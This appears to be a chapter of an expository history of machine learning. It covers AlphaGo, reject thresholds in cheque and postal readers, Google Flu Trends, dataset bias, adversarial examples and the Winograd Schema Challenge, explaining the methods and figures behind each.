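In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. If two players were equally strong, a given one would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time. A stronger version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around the start of 2017, which showed that the program was stronger than the best human players.

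Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributed. AlphaGo running on a single machine had an Elo rating of about 2,900, while the move-predicting network without search had about 1,500. With that gap, the network should win about one game in 3,000 against the full program. Learned recognition made the search manageable, but in 2015 it could not beat a professional without search.

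In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play. Without search, its network had a rating of about 3,050, close to that of the full AlphaGo system that had beaten Fan Hui. Search raised the rating to almost 5,200.

AlphaGo had also trained on far more games than a person could play. If Lee, who was 33 at the time of the match, had played ten games a day since he was five, he would have played about 100,000, compared with AlphaGo's 30 million. He won his one game after making a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo played badly for several moves afterwards, but its estimate of its chance of winning fell little during them.

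Later in 2017 DeepMind applied the method to chess as well as Go and the Japanese game shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, beat one of the strongest chess programs of the day while examining fewer than 100,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth as many as Deep Blue. It still needed a separately trained network for each of the three games.

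## Systems in everyday use

A recognition program can be worth using long before it is as accurate as a person. A cheque reader that makes more mistakes than a clerk still saves a bank money if it reads the easy cheques and leaves the hard ones to the clerk. Banks and post offices used recognition this way in the 1990s. They cared about what share of items the machine read correctly, read wrongly, and passed to a person.

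### The reject threshold

Most classifiers give every possible answer a score, which engineers can convert into a measure of confidence. The program then gives an answer only when this measure is above a threshold.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 handwritten numbers and gets 50 wrong, an error of 5%. Its engineers then make it refuse the 100 it is least sure of. If its confidence had nothing to do with being right, those 100 would contain about 5 of the mistakes, and 45 mistakes in 900 answers is still 5%. But if they contain 40 of the mistakes, only 10 are left in 900 answers, and the error falls to 1.1%. In general,

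error on the answers given = e(1 − m)/(1 − r)

where e is the error without refusals, r is the share of inputs refused, and m is the share of all mistakes that fall among them. The invented figures are realistic. An early version of LeCun's postcode network reached an error of 1% by refusing about 9% of the digits.

Refusing more inputs soon loses many correct answers for each mistake it prevents. In the example, the first 100 refusals prevent 40 mistakes and lose 60 correct answers. If the next 100 prevent only 5 mistakes, they lose 95 correct answers.

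The best threshold depends on costs. According to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*, the US Postal Service paid more than $55 to sort 1,000 letters by hand and about $5 to sort them by machine. Refusing a letter therefore costs about 5 cents. If a misdirected letter costs 50 cents to put right, and p is the probability that the machine's answer is correct, the machine should answer when

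(1 − p) × 50 < 5, or p > 0.9

If a mistake cost $5, the threshold would be 99%. The rule works only if the program's confidence is accurate. A program that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 99% will let through ten times as many mistakes as its operator expects.

### Reading bank cheques

LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error. People would read the other half. The team's own reader worked in five steps:

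1. Find every part of the cheque that might be the amount in figures. Business cheques also carry dates, cheque numbers and other strings of digits.
2. Cut each part into pieces of ink and keep many possible groupings, because touching digits can be separated in several ways.
3. Run the convolutional network LeNet-5 on each group, with 95 possible characters and an extra category for rubbish.
4. Discard any string of characters that is not a valid amount.
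5. Add up the penalties for each remaining reading and choose the reading with the lowest total.

The lowest total is no measure of confidence by itself, since a close rival may exist. The program therefore compared the best reading with all the others:

confidence = e^(−lowest penalty) ÷ sum of e^(−penalty) over all readings

If three readings have penalties of 1, 4 and 5, the confidence in the first is 94%. If the second reading's penalty is 1.5 instead of 4, the confidence in the first falls to 62%, although its penalty is the same.

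The team tested the reader on 646 machine-printed business cheques.

| | Read correctly | Read wrongly | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 68% | 1% | 31% |
| New system | 82% | 1% | 17% |

With the new system, people had to read little more than half as many cheques as before. LeCun and colleagues credited a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for valid amounts, and a design that was easy to adjust. The error rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because 1% of 646 cheques is about six, and another sample could easily have had three or twelve.

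NCR built the system into its cheque readers. From June 1996 it ran in several American banks, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. The banks' continued use of it is evidence that it could cope with variations in pens, stamps and creases that no researcher had selected, which a test on 646 cheques could not show. But the daily totals don't show how much of the success came from the network and how much from hand-coded rules for finding and cutting up the amount. They also don't show that the program understood anything about money, since it needed only the shapes of the characters and a list of permitted sequences.

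### Reading postal addresses

A letter sorter first has to find the address. Edward Kubert, who managed imaging technology at the US Postal Service, said, "You would be surprised where you find the address on some mail." The postcode, town and street have to agree with one another, which provides a useful check.

The Postal Service's remote computer readers processed images of envelopes, and people at keyboards handled those the machines could not read. According to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999), the readers handled 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% two years later, with a goal of 80% by 2001. Tech Monitor later reported that the machines read 86% of handwritten addresses and 93% of printed ones. It dated the 2% figure to 1995, when the machines read 35% of printed addresses. By either date, the rise from 2% to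 about 53% took at most four years.

The savings were large because the Postal Service handled so many letters. It expected a later upgrade to raise the read rate by eight percentage points and save more than $92.5 million a year. At a saving of 5 cents a letter, that corresponds to about 1.85 billion letters a year.

A read rate means little without an error rate, since an operator can raise the read rate by lowering the threshold. The upgrade contract in 1999 therefore included incentives both for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors. An operator always knows its read rate because the machine counts its own refusals, but it may know its error rate only roughly, because somebody has to read the envelopes to find the mistakes. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* describes a plan to collect a million images of handwritten mail from at least 120 of the 251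 sites. Checking the answers was so expensive that people would do it only for a smaller sample.

In 2009 researchers compared three recognisers on digits from a real application and found it impossible to predict the error rates from results on the MNIST benchmark.

### The Viola and Jones face detector

Some systems must make decisions too quickly to consult a person. *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a program that found faces in video at 15 frames a second on an ordinary 700 MHz Pentium III processor. Each frame was 384 by 288 pixels, so the processor had about 420 clock cycles per pixel, even though each pixel could belong to many possible faces of different sizes and positions.

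One face detection program moves a window over the picture at many sizes and checks whether each window contains a face. It compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. A learning algorithm uses labelled examples to select the most useful comparisons.

Almost no windows contain a face, so Viola and Jones arranged the comparisons in a cascade. The first stage makes very few comparisons and discards windows that are clearly not faces. The rest go on to the next stage, which examines them more closely. Suppose there are ten stages, and each keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach it. The cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the faces, and 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the other windows. It is fast because a window without a face goes through only 1.4 stages on average. With 50,000 windows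 per frame, it would still produce about one false face every three frames.

The face detector tests each window of an image in stages, each with a reject threshold. A rejected window is classed as "no face" and is not checked again, even by a person. The detector was faster than the best earlier systems and found about as many faces. It was designed for faces seen from the front and could not identify people. Digital cameras later used detectors of this kind to focus on faces.

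### Web translation and voice search

Google opened a statistical translation service to the public in 2006, built on the kind of phrase tables and word counts whose learning curves Och had shown. In 2016 the company said that more than 500 million people used it and that it translated over 100 billion words a day. The service translated whatever people typed, however doubtful the result. Readers had to judge the translations themselves, though people who need a translation usually can't check it against the original. Such translations are often good enough for getting the gist of a web page. The volume is good evidence that rough, free translation was useful, but it does not measure accuracy.

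Speech recognisers in phones also relied on their users, who could see the transcript of a dictated search and try again if it was wrong. Deep networks entered Google's voice search in 2012, soon after their success on laboratory tests. Hinton and colleagues reported that a network trained on 5,870 hours of Google's voice recordings reduced the word error rate from 16.0% to 12.3%. Outsiders could not repeat this test, as they could tests on Switchboard, because the recordings belonged to Google. Communications of the ACM noted in 2013 that researchers often did not clearly understand why one technique worked better than another.

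### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from people's searches with a delay of about a day. Flu Trends learned from examples as a classifier does, but it produced a number instead of a category.

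Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC let a program choose the search terms. It started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and computed each one's share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions. It then tested how well each search alone could predict the CDC's figures, using the formula

logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε

where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the search's share of all searches, α is a fitted number, ε is the error, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This took 450 million fits. The program ranked the searches by their success on weeks left out of the fitting and added up the best ones. A total of 45 searches gave the best predictions.

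The program's estimates matched the CDC's figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 for 2003 to 2007 and 0.97 for 42 later weeks of data that the program had never used.

However, the model was fitted to only 128 weeks of data in each region, drawn from four winters. If one unrelated search in a million happened to rise and fall with the flu over those weeks, there would be 50 such searches, more than the 45 in the model. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best-matching searches, though not among the 45, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The 42 later weeks were a weak safeguard against such coincidences because they covered another ordinary winter, when basketball searches would again have tracked the flu.

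### The missed wave and the overestimates

A new strain of flu spread in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. Google revised its Flu Trends model that September, using data from the start of the pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the original and revised models with official figures. The table gives the share of medical visits for flu-like illness at each peak, as published at the time.

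| Outbreak | Official figures | Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| United States, winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, winter 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The comparisons for New York City are rougher because the official figures count visits to emergency departments and the first Flu Trends figure is for the whole state. But the original model also missed the spring wave nationally.

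The failure of Google Flu Trends in the spring wave was hard to see from the correlation between its estimates and the official figures. For the whole country, R² was 0.91, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line. But correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. In New York City, the estimates rose by about a twentieth as much as the official figures. Estimates that always rose and fell by exactly a twentieth as much would correlate perfectly and still miss 95% of the outbreak. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), from Google and the CDC, had concluded in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the original model performed well in the pandemic. Olson and colleagues objected that simple correlation was an inadequate test, and recommended also comparing the start, peak and total size of each outbreak.

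David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that Google Flu Trends had begun overestimating flu cases well before the bad winter of 2012–13. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A projection from old CDC figures was more accurate, even when the figures were three weeks old, which was damaging for a service whose main advantage was speed.

### Why the estimates were too high

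One common explanation for the high estimates was that news reports about a severe flu season had led healthy people to search for symptoms. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this risk when they introduced the system. Lazer and colleagues thought it could not fully explain the error, because the estimates stayed high for two years and the revised model had handled earlier scares.

"The Parable of Google Flu: Traps in Big Data Analysis" (2014) suggested that changes to Google's search engine may have caused errors in Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, so somebody who typed "flu" might be led to search for treatments too. In 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends'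 errors. The model assumed a fixed relation between searches and illness, but other Google engineers were changing how people searched.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Google never published the 45 search terms, and the few examples it gave didn't seem to match the model's output. Outsiders therefore could not test the explanation by rerunning the model without the suspect terms.

### Combining searches with official counts

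A cheque reader could pass a doubtful cheque to a clerk. Flu Trends published an estimate every week, but its model was not corrected during the season with the CDC's figures, which arrived soon afterwards. Lazer and colleagues showed that using CDC figures reduced the average error, which was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for a projection from earlier CDC figures, and 0.232 for a combination of the two. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, also found that adding Flu Trends to past flu figures reduced the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%.

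Stefansen (2014), a Google engineer, admitted in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that the service had overestimated flu in 2012–13, and announced a new model that would use CDC data as the season progressed. But Kandula and Shaman (2019) found in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the new model was not much better than earlier ones.

Kandula and Shaman also thought that critics had been too harsh. Many doctors report late, so the CDC revises its first figures for weeks, and earlier studies had compared Flu Trends with the final figures, which were not available at the time. Even so, leaving out 2012–13, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. Its typical error was therefore about 1.6 times as large, though its estimates were available six days sooner. A model that corrected each new estimate using recent CDC and Flu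 Trends figures reduced the squared error by 44%, and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

Google stopped publishing flu estimates in August 2015 and, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), offered its data to research institutions. It told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data. Researchers still use searches to estimate flu. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) combines them with official hospital counts, which come out a week late. In *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024), Google researchers replaced selected search terms with a language model's numerical summary of searches, partly because using individual terms makes overfitting more likely. Tom's Hardware reported their claim that this method, using search data alone,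 matches or beats more complex ones. The original Flu Trends model had also fitted past seasons very well, so the claim needs to be tested on future ones.

### Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google's new photo service had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Google apologised, and one of its engineers, Yonatan Zunger, said the company was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on words that needed special care when labelling pictures of people.

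The immediate remedy was to remove the label. In 2018 the magazine *Wired* tested the service with 40,000 pictures that included many animals. The service found pandas and poodles easily, but searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing. The *New York Times* found in 2023 that the service still could not find gorillas.

Top-5 error counts this mistake the same as confusing a teapot with a jug, so a program can score very well and still produce labels that insult its users. The threshold rule accounts for the difference. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a refusal, the program should give the label only when its estimated probability of being right is above 99.99%. To check that such estimates are accurate, engineers would need tens of thousands of pictures with estimates that high, including enough pictures of dark-skinned people to reveal a problem specific to them.

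Removing the "gorilla" label prevents the insult, but it also stops the system from labelling real gorillas and does not correct the underlying network. The public learned of the mistake from a user's complaint, but without the label, users can no longer tell whether the network still confuses people with gorillas.

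## Experiments that probed for failures

A user came across the Google Photos mistake while looking through his own pictures. Researchers have also looked for such failures deliberately. They trained programs on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, altered pictures by amounts too small to see, put the texture of one object on the shape of another, and wrote sentences that seemed to require common sense. Because the researchers chose unusual inputs, their results reveal little about how often a program fails in ordinary use, but they provide evidence that a benchmark score can't about what a program relies on when it succeeds. More data and computing have since removed or reduced some of these failures, but not all.

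### Name That Dataset

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) used a test called "Name That Dataset" to measure how well a classifier could tell which collection a photograph came from. This would be hard if the collections all represented the visible world fairly. Torralba and Efros trained a support vector machine on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and tested it on new images. It identified the correct collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

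Some of this is harmless, since one collection may have more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from five collections. The program was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and a collection called LabelMe often had cars partly hidden by small objects.

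They then trained each program on one collection to pick out photographs with cars in them, and tested it on all six collections that had suitable labels. The scores are average precision, in per cent.

| Training collection | Tested on the same collection | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
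| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

A single row is hard to interpret because the other five collections may be harder or easier than the program's own. The bottom row avoids this problem because each collection counts equally as a test in both averages. On average, the programs scored about half as well on other collections as on their own.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how useful training examples from one image collection were for a test on another. On the PASCAL VOC test, one LabelMe car was about 0.26 times as useful as a PASCAL car. A team that had 1,250 PASCAL cars and wanted an improvement that takes ten times as much data would therefore need 12,500 PASCAL cars or about 48,000 LabelMe cars (12,500 ÷ 0.26). On the Caltech-101 test, cars from the other collections didn't help at all. A learning curve drawn with training and test images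 from the same collection can therefore greatly overstate how much more images would improve results on other collections.

The differences have several causes. Photographers have habits. In 2011, for example, nearly every mug in Google's image search had its handle on the right. People also label the same thing differently. A less obvious cause is the choice of pictures that do not show the object. Boats are nearly always on water, so a program can find boats by detecting water unless its training set includes plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against background images from all six collections, precision fell by 16% to 20% for three of them.

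The programs used hand-designed features, so the algorithms may be partly responsible for the failures. People grow up in narrow surroundings, yet still recognise cars abroad. Torralba and Efros accepted this argument, but pointed out that if a collection shows only the rear of racing cars, no reasonable algorithm could conclude that a family car seen from the side is also a car.

### The same test with web-scale collections

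Later collections were thousands of times larger and drew on much more of the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three of them, using a million training images from each. A modern convolutional network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, reached 77.8%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

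Liu and He checked whether the network was just memorising images. They split one collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but was right on only about 33% of new images, the level expected by chance. They also tried to destroy any invisible traces of image processing by adding noise, or by blurring or shrinking the images. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 68.4%. They concluded that the network had found real differences in content.

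Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) doubted this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, partly because a network with only 7,000 weights had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's study, far more than the researchers scored. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to one format leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Networks could do the task even with computer-generated patterns that show no objects. When Saleknia and Sabokrou had a program group the images by content, without telling it which collection each came from, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance.

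Sorting photographs by content is a weak test of whether collections differ. A program that sorts them into three groups might separate people, products and landscapes, and every collection has some of each. If half the pictures in one collection showed people and only 30% in another did, that would be a real difference, but the groups would barely match the collections. The difference in content is probably smaller than the 84.7% suggests but larger than the near-chance result suggests.

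The practical problem remains. Liu and He trained a separate network on each of six image collections, and the network trained on a given collection did best on new images from it. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with no more images in total, did best on average. Larger and more varied training sets have helped in some cases. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks when researchers switched the test images from photographs to sketches and other unusual pictures of the same objects.

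### Changes too small to see

Soon after AlexNet's success, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google and several universities searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. The changes they found, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), were hardly perceptible. Lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University (2021) reproduce photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The same altered picture often misled another network trained on different images, so the cause could not be an accident of one network's training.

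At first people suspected that deep networks were too complicated and had overfitted. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too simple, in the sense that they behave too much like one large weighted sum. Consider a linear classifier, and change every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the pixel's weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

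change in score = ε × m × n

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. AlexNet's input has 150,528 numbers. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. A score of −5, which gives a sigmoid output of 0.7%, would become 5.5, which gives an output of 99.6%.

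Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows with the square root of n, about 388 here, so they would move the score by only about 0.03. Camera noise therefore seldom changes a label, even though a carefully chosen change of the same size can.

A deep network has no single list of weights for the pixels, but backpropagation can supply something equivalent. The backward sweep that gives the slope of the error for every weight can also give it for every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by one small step in the direction that increases the error:

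new pixel = old pixel + ε × (the sign of the slope)

One sweep made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. The MNIST experiments used a larger step, a quarter of the range from white to black, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A multilayer network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The linear classifier's failure is good evidence that depth is not the cause of these errors.

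The linear explanation is not quite right. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear only within small regions, and its slopes change wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original picture and its altered version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the argument. But if the slopes change only a little at most boundaries, the sum still moves far in one direction. The success of a one-step method suggests that something like this often happens.

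### Fragile patterns that are really there

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in photographs. These patterns are too faint for people to notice, but they correlate with particular categories, so training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using them. To test this, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a network misclassified it, then labelled the picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. It must have learned to do this from the faint patterns, because the visible objects in its training pictures didn't match their labels.

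On this account, collecting more photographs of the same kind would not remove the weakness, because the new photographs would contain the same fragile patterns. The account also explains why one altered picture misleads many networks, since they all learn from similar patterns. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had shown an extreme case, a single faint pattern that was likely to change the label of almost any photograph it was added to and that worked on several networks.

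People may be able to recognise some of the patterns. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the changes that mislead several different networks. Much of what looked like noise cancelled out, revealing recognisable shapes, such as a frog. The researchers did not rule out other causes of the misclassifications.

### Attempts at a defence

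An obvious defence is to train on altered pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new altered pictures throughout training, and the error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training with random noise of the same size left the error on altered digits between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

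The 17.9% error rate made the network look more robust than it was, because the test used the same one-step method as the training. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was also still 81.4%. Other researchers soon found that attacks with many small steps could defeat networks trained this way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and defeated most of them, often because the defence had only made the slopes harder to compute.

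Training against many-step attacks has held up better. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found that more computing power and more artificial training pictures kept raising accuracy on small altered photographs, but so slowly that scale alone looked like an impractical way to reach human performance. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* argued that it affects most convolutional networks. Of the failures that researchers found before 2016, this one has responded least to the methods that removed others.

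### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made pictures that, unlike adversarial examples, people cannot recognize, but that a network labels with near certainty. One of their methods imitated evolution. A program made random changes to a set of pictures, kept those that a network scored highest for some category, and repeated the process many times. One of the resulting pictures looks like television static, but a network trained on ImageNet labelled it a lion with more than 99% confidence.

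A network like this divides 100% confidence among its 1,000 categories and has no output for "none of these". A confidence of 99.99% for "lion" therefore means only that the picture has far more of whatever distinguishes lions than of whatever distinguishes the other 999 categories. This is useful information about a photograph of an animal but means very little for static.

Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images and retrained their networks. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015), this made the ImageNet network much harder to fool. The MNIST network still classified newly evolved nonsense images with 99.99% confidence. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that images evolved on one network could also fool another that differed only in its random starting weights.

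For a similar reason, LeCun's cheque reader in the 1990s had an extra category for rubbish. Its designers knew what rubbish to expect, mostly badly cut characters, but a network that labels photographs may receive anything. The results are a problem for practical systems, which depend on reject thresholds. A threshold screens out inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, and these experiments show that confidence can be highest for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

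### Texture against shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common account that early layers of convolutional networks find edges and later layers combine them into shapes. They used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually call that picture a cat, but a standard 50-layer ResNet assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

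Relying on texture is a shortcut, like identifying boats by the water around them. Elephant skin is a reliable sign of elephants in ImageNet, so a network can score well without learning their outline. To find out whether the design or the training pictures were responsible, the researchers repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The same ResNet design, trained on the repainted pictures, relied much more on shape. It was also more accurate and more robust to image distortions. The convolutional design therefore did not prevent the network from learning shapes, but the network could classify ordinary photographs well mostly without them.

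Larger networks have closed much of this gap without special training pictures. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a Vision Transformer with 22 billion weights, followed shape far more often than the earlier networks, though still somewhat less often than people. Its designers had also changed the kind of network and the training data, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone. In a 2021 paper, a group led by Robert Geirhos found that the best networks trained on very large collections matched or beat people on many kinds of distorted picture. The networks still tended to make mistakes on different pictures than people did, so similar accuracy did not mean they used the same clues.

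### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that a program should not be able to pass by shortcuts. The questions use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. His best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The answer is obvious to a person. People seem to reason that a thing fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, so either a large trophy or a small suitcase could be the problem.

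A program that ignores the changed word, such as one that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple associations could settle. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so the question needs no reasoning about the situation. The rules were so demanding that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the questions, could produce only about three pairs an hour.

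A contest followed in July 2016. Before it, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz tested the questions on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The contest's opening round had 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published writing and not in pairs. Some had more than two possible answers, and the expected score for guessing was 45%, according to a contestant's blog, Artificial Detective (2019). Four contestants entered six programs. The best program got 35 of the 60 right, or 58%, according to *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. No program qualified for the round with true Winograd pairs, so the organisers did not hold it.

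Guessing would give 27 right answers on average, with a standard error of about 3.9. The winning score is about two standard errors above that, which is not much for the best of six entries. The lowest score, 19, is about two standard errors below it.

Three years later, programs had almost reached the human level on the paired sentences.

| Date | Questions | Best accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
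| July 2016 | 60 pronouns from the contest | 58% | 45% |
| 2018 | 285 sentences from pairs | 57.1% | 50% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 72.5% | 50% |
| November 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 90.1% | 50% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the later ones from Kocijan and colleagues. The 2019 programs were language models, which can answer by putting each noun in place of the pronoun and choosing the more probable sentence. The successful ones first learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and were then trained further on pronoun questions. The program that reached 90.1% was trained on a new set of about 44,000 such questions written by Mechanical Turk workers.

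### What the defeat showed

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had built and promoted the test, concluded that it had never measured common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what these pronouns refer to, because people seem to use it. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire ingenious tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and others made similar predictions. These warnings came before any program did well, so they were not a case of sceptics dismissing a test once a machine had passed it, as critics sometimes accuse them of doing.

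Yanai Elazar and colleagues thought the scoring was too lenient, some questions contained accidental clues, and training text might have given away knowledge or answers. When they changed the scoring and training to correct for this, the programs' accuracy fell substantially. Stricter scoring can count a pair as correct only if the program gets both its sentences right. Guessing then gives 25% instead of 50%, and a program that gets 90% of sentences right could get between 80% and 90% of pairs right.

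Accidental clues alone can't explain the result. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody must get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Even if the program got all 37 right this way, it would still have answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

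The extra training on similar questions is a more serious concern, because a program may learn to use a fact about sizes only to interpret pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues note that Elazar's criticism applies to programs with this extra training, not to later language models without it. They also list failures of common sense in speech, vision and language programs, but those examples are all from systems of 2022 or earlier.

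The specific failure of 2016 disappeared with more text and larger networks, though the sentences had hardly changed. Researchers still disagreed about whether 273 short questions could measure a general ability, and Kocijan and colleagues thought no set of short multiple-choice questions could. They suggested having programs answer freely about long documents or carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions, although the results would be harder to score.

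### Causal models, intuitive physics and composition

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that pattern recognition was the wrong model for much of human learning. They used Lake's program, which learned a new character from one example, to show that another approach could work. They also named three things they thought machines would need.

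A captioning network of the time described a photograph of a plane crash as a plane parked on the tarmac. It recognised the right objects but not what was happening to them, because it lacked a causal model, which represents how a situation came about and what would change it.

Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to start with an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology. Infants expect hidden objects to still exist and people to act for reasons. A network trained on pictures of block towers could learn to predict whether a tower would fall, but it needed a very large number of examples to answer that one question. A person can also say which way the tower will fall, or how to steady it.

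The remaining ingredients were composition, the ability to build new ideas out of known parts, and "learning-to-learn", the use of earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. Lake and colleagues illustrated them with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Someone who knows the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible. DeepMind's Atari network had learned one goal and would have needed retraining for another.

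The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2017 with more than two dozen replies. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted most of the list but wanted machines to acquire these abilities themselves, with as little as possible built in by hand. Steven Hansen, James McClelland and colleagues objected to building in compositional representations and expected networks to learn to use prior knowledge through training. Davis and Gary Marcus, by contrast, argued that causal models were only a beginning, because people often reason well about physical events without enough information to simulate them.

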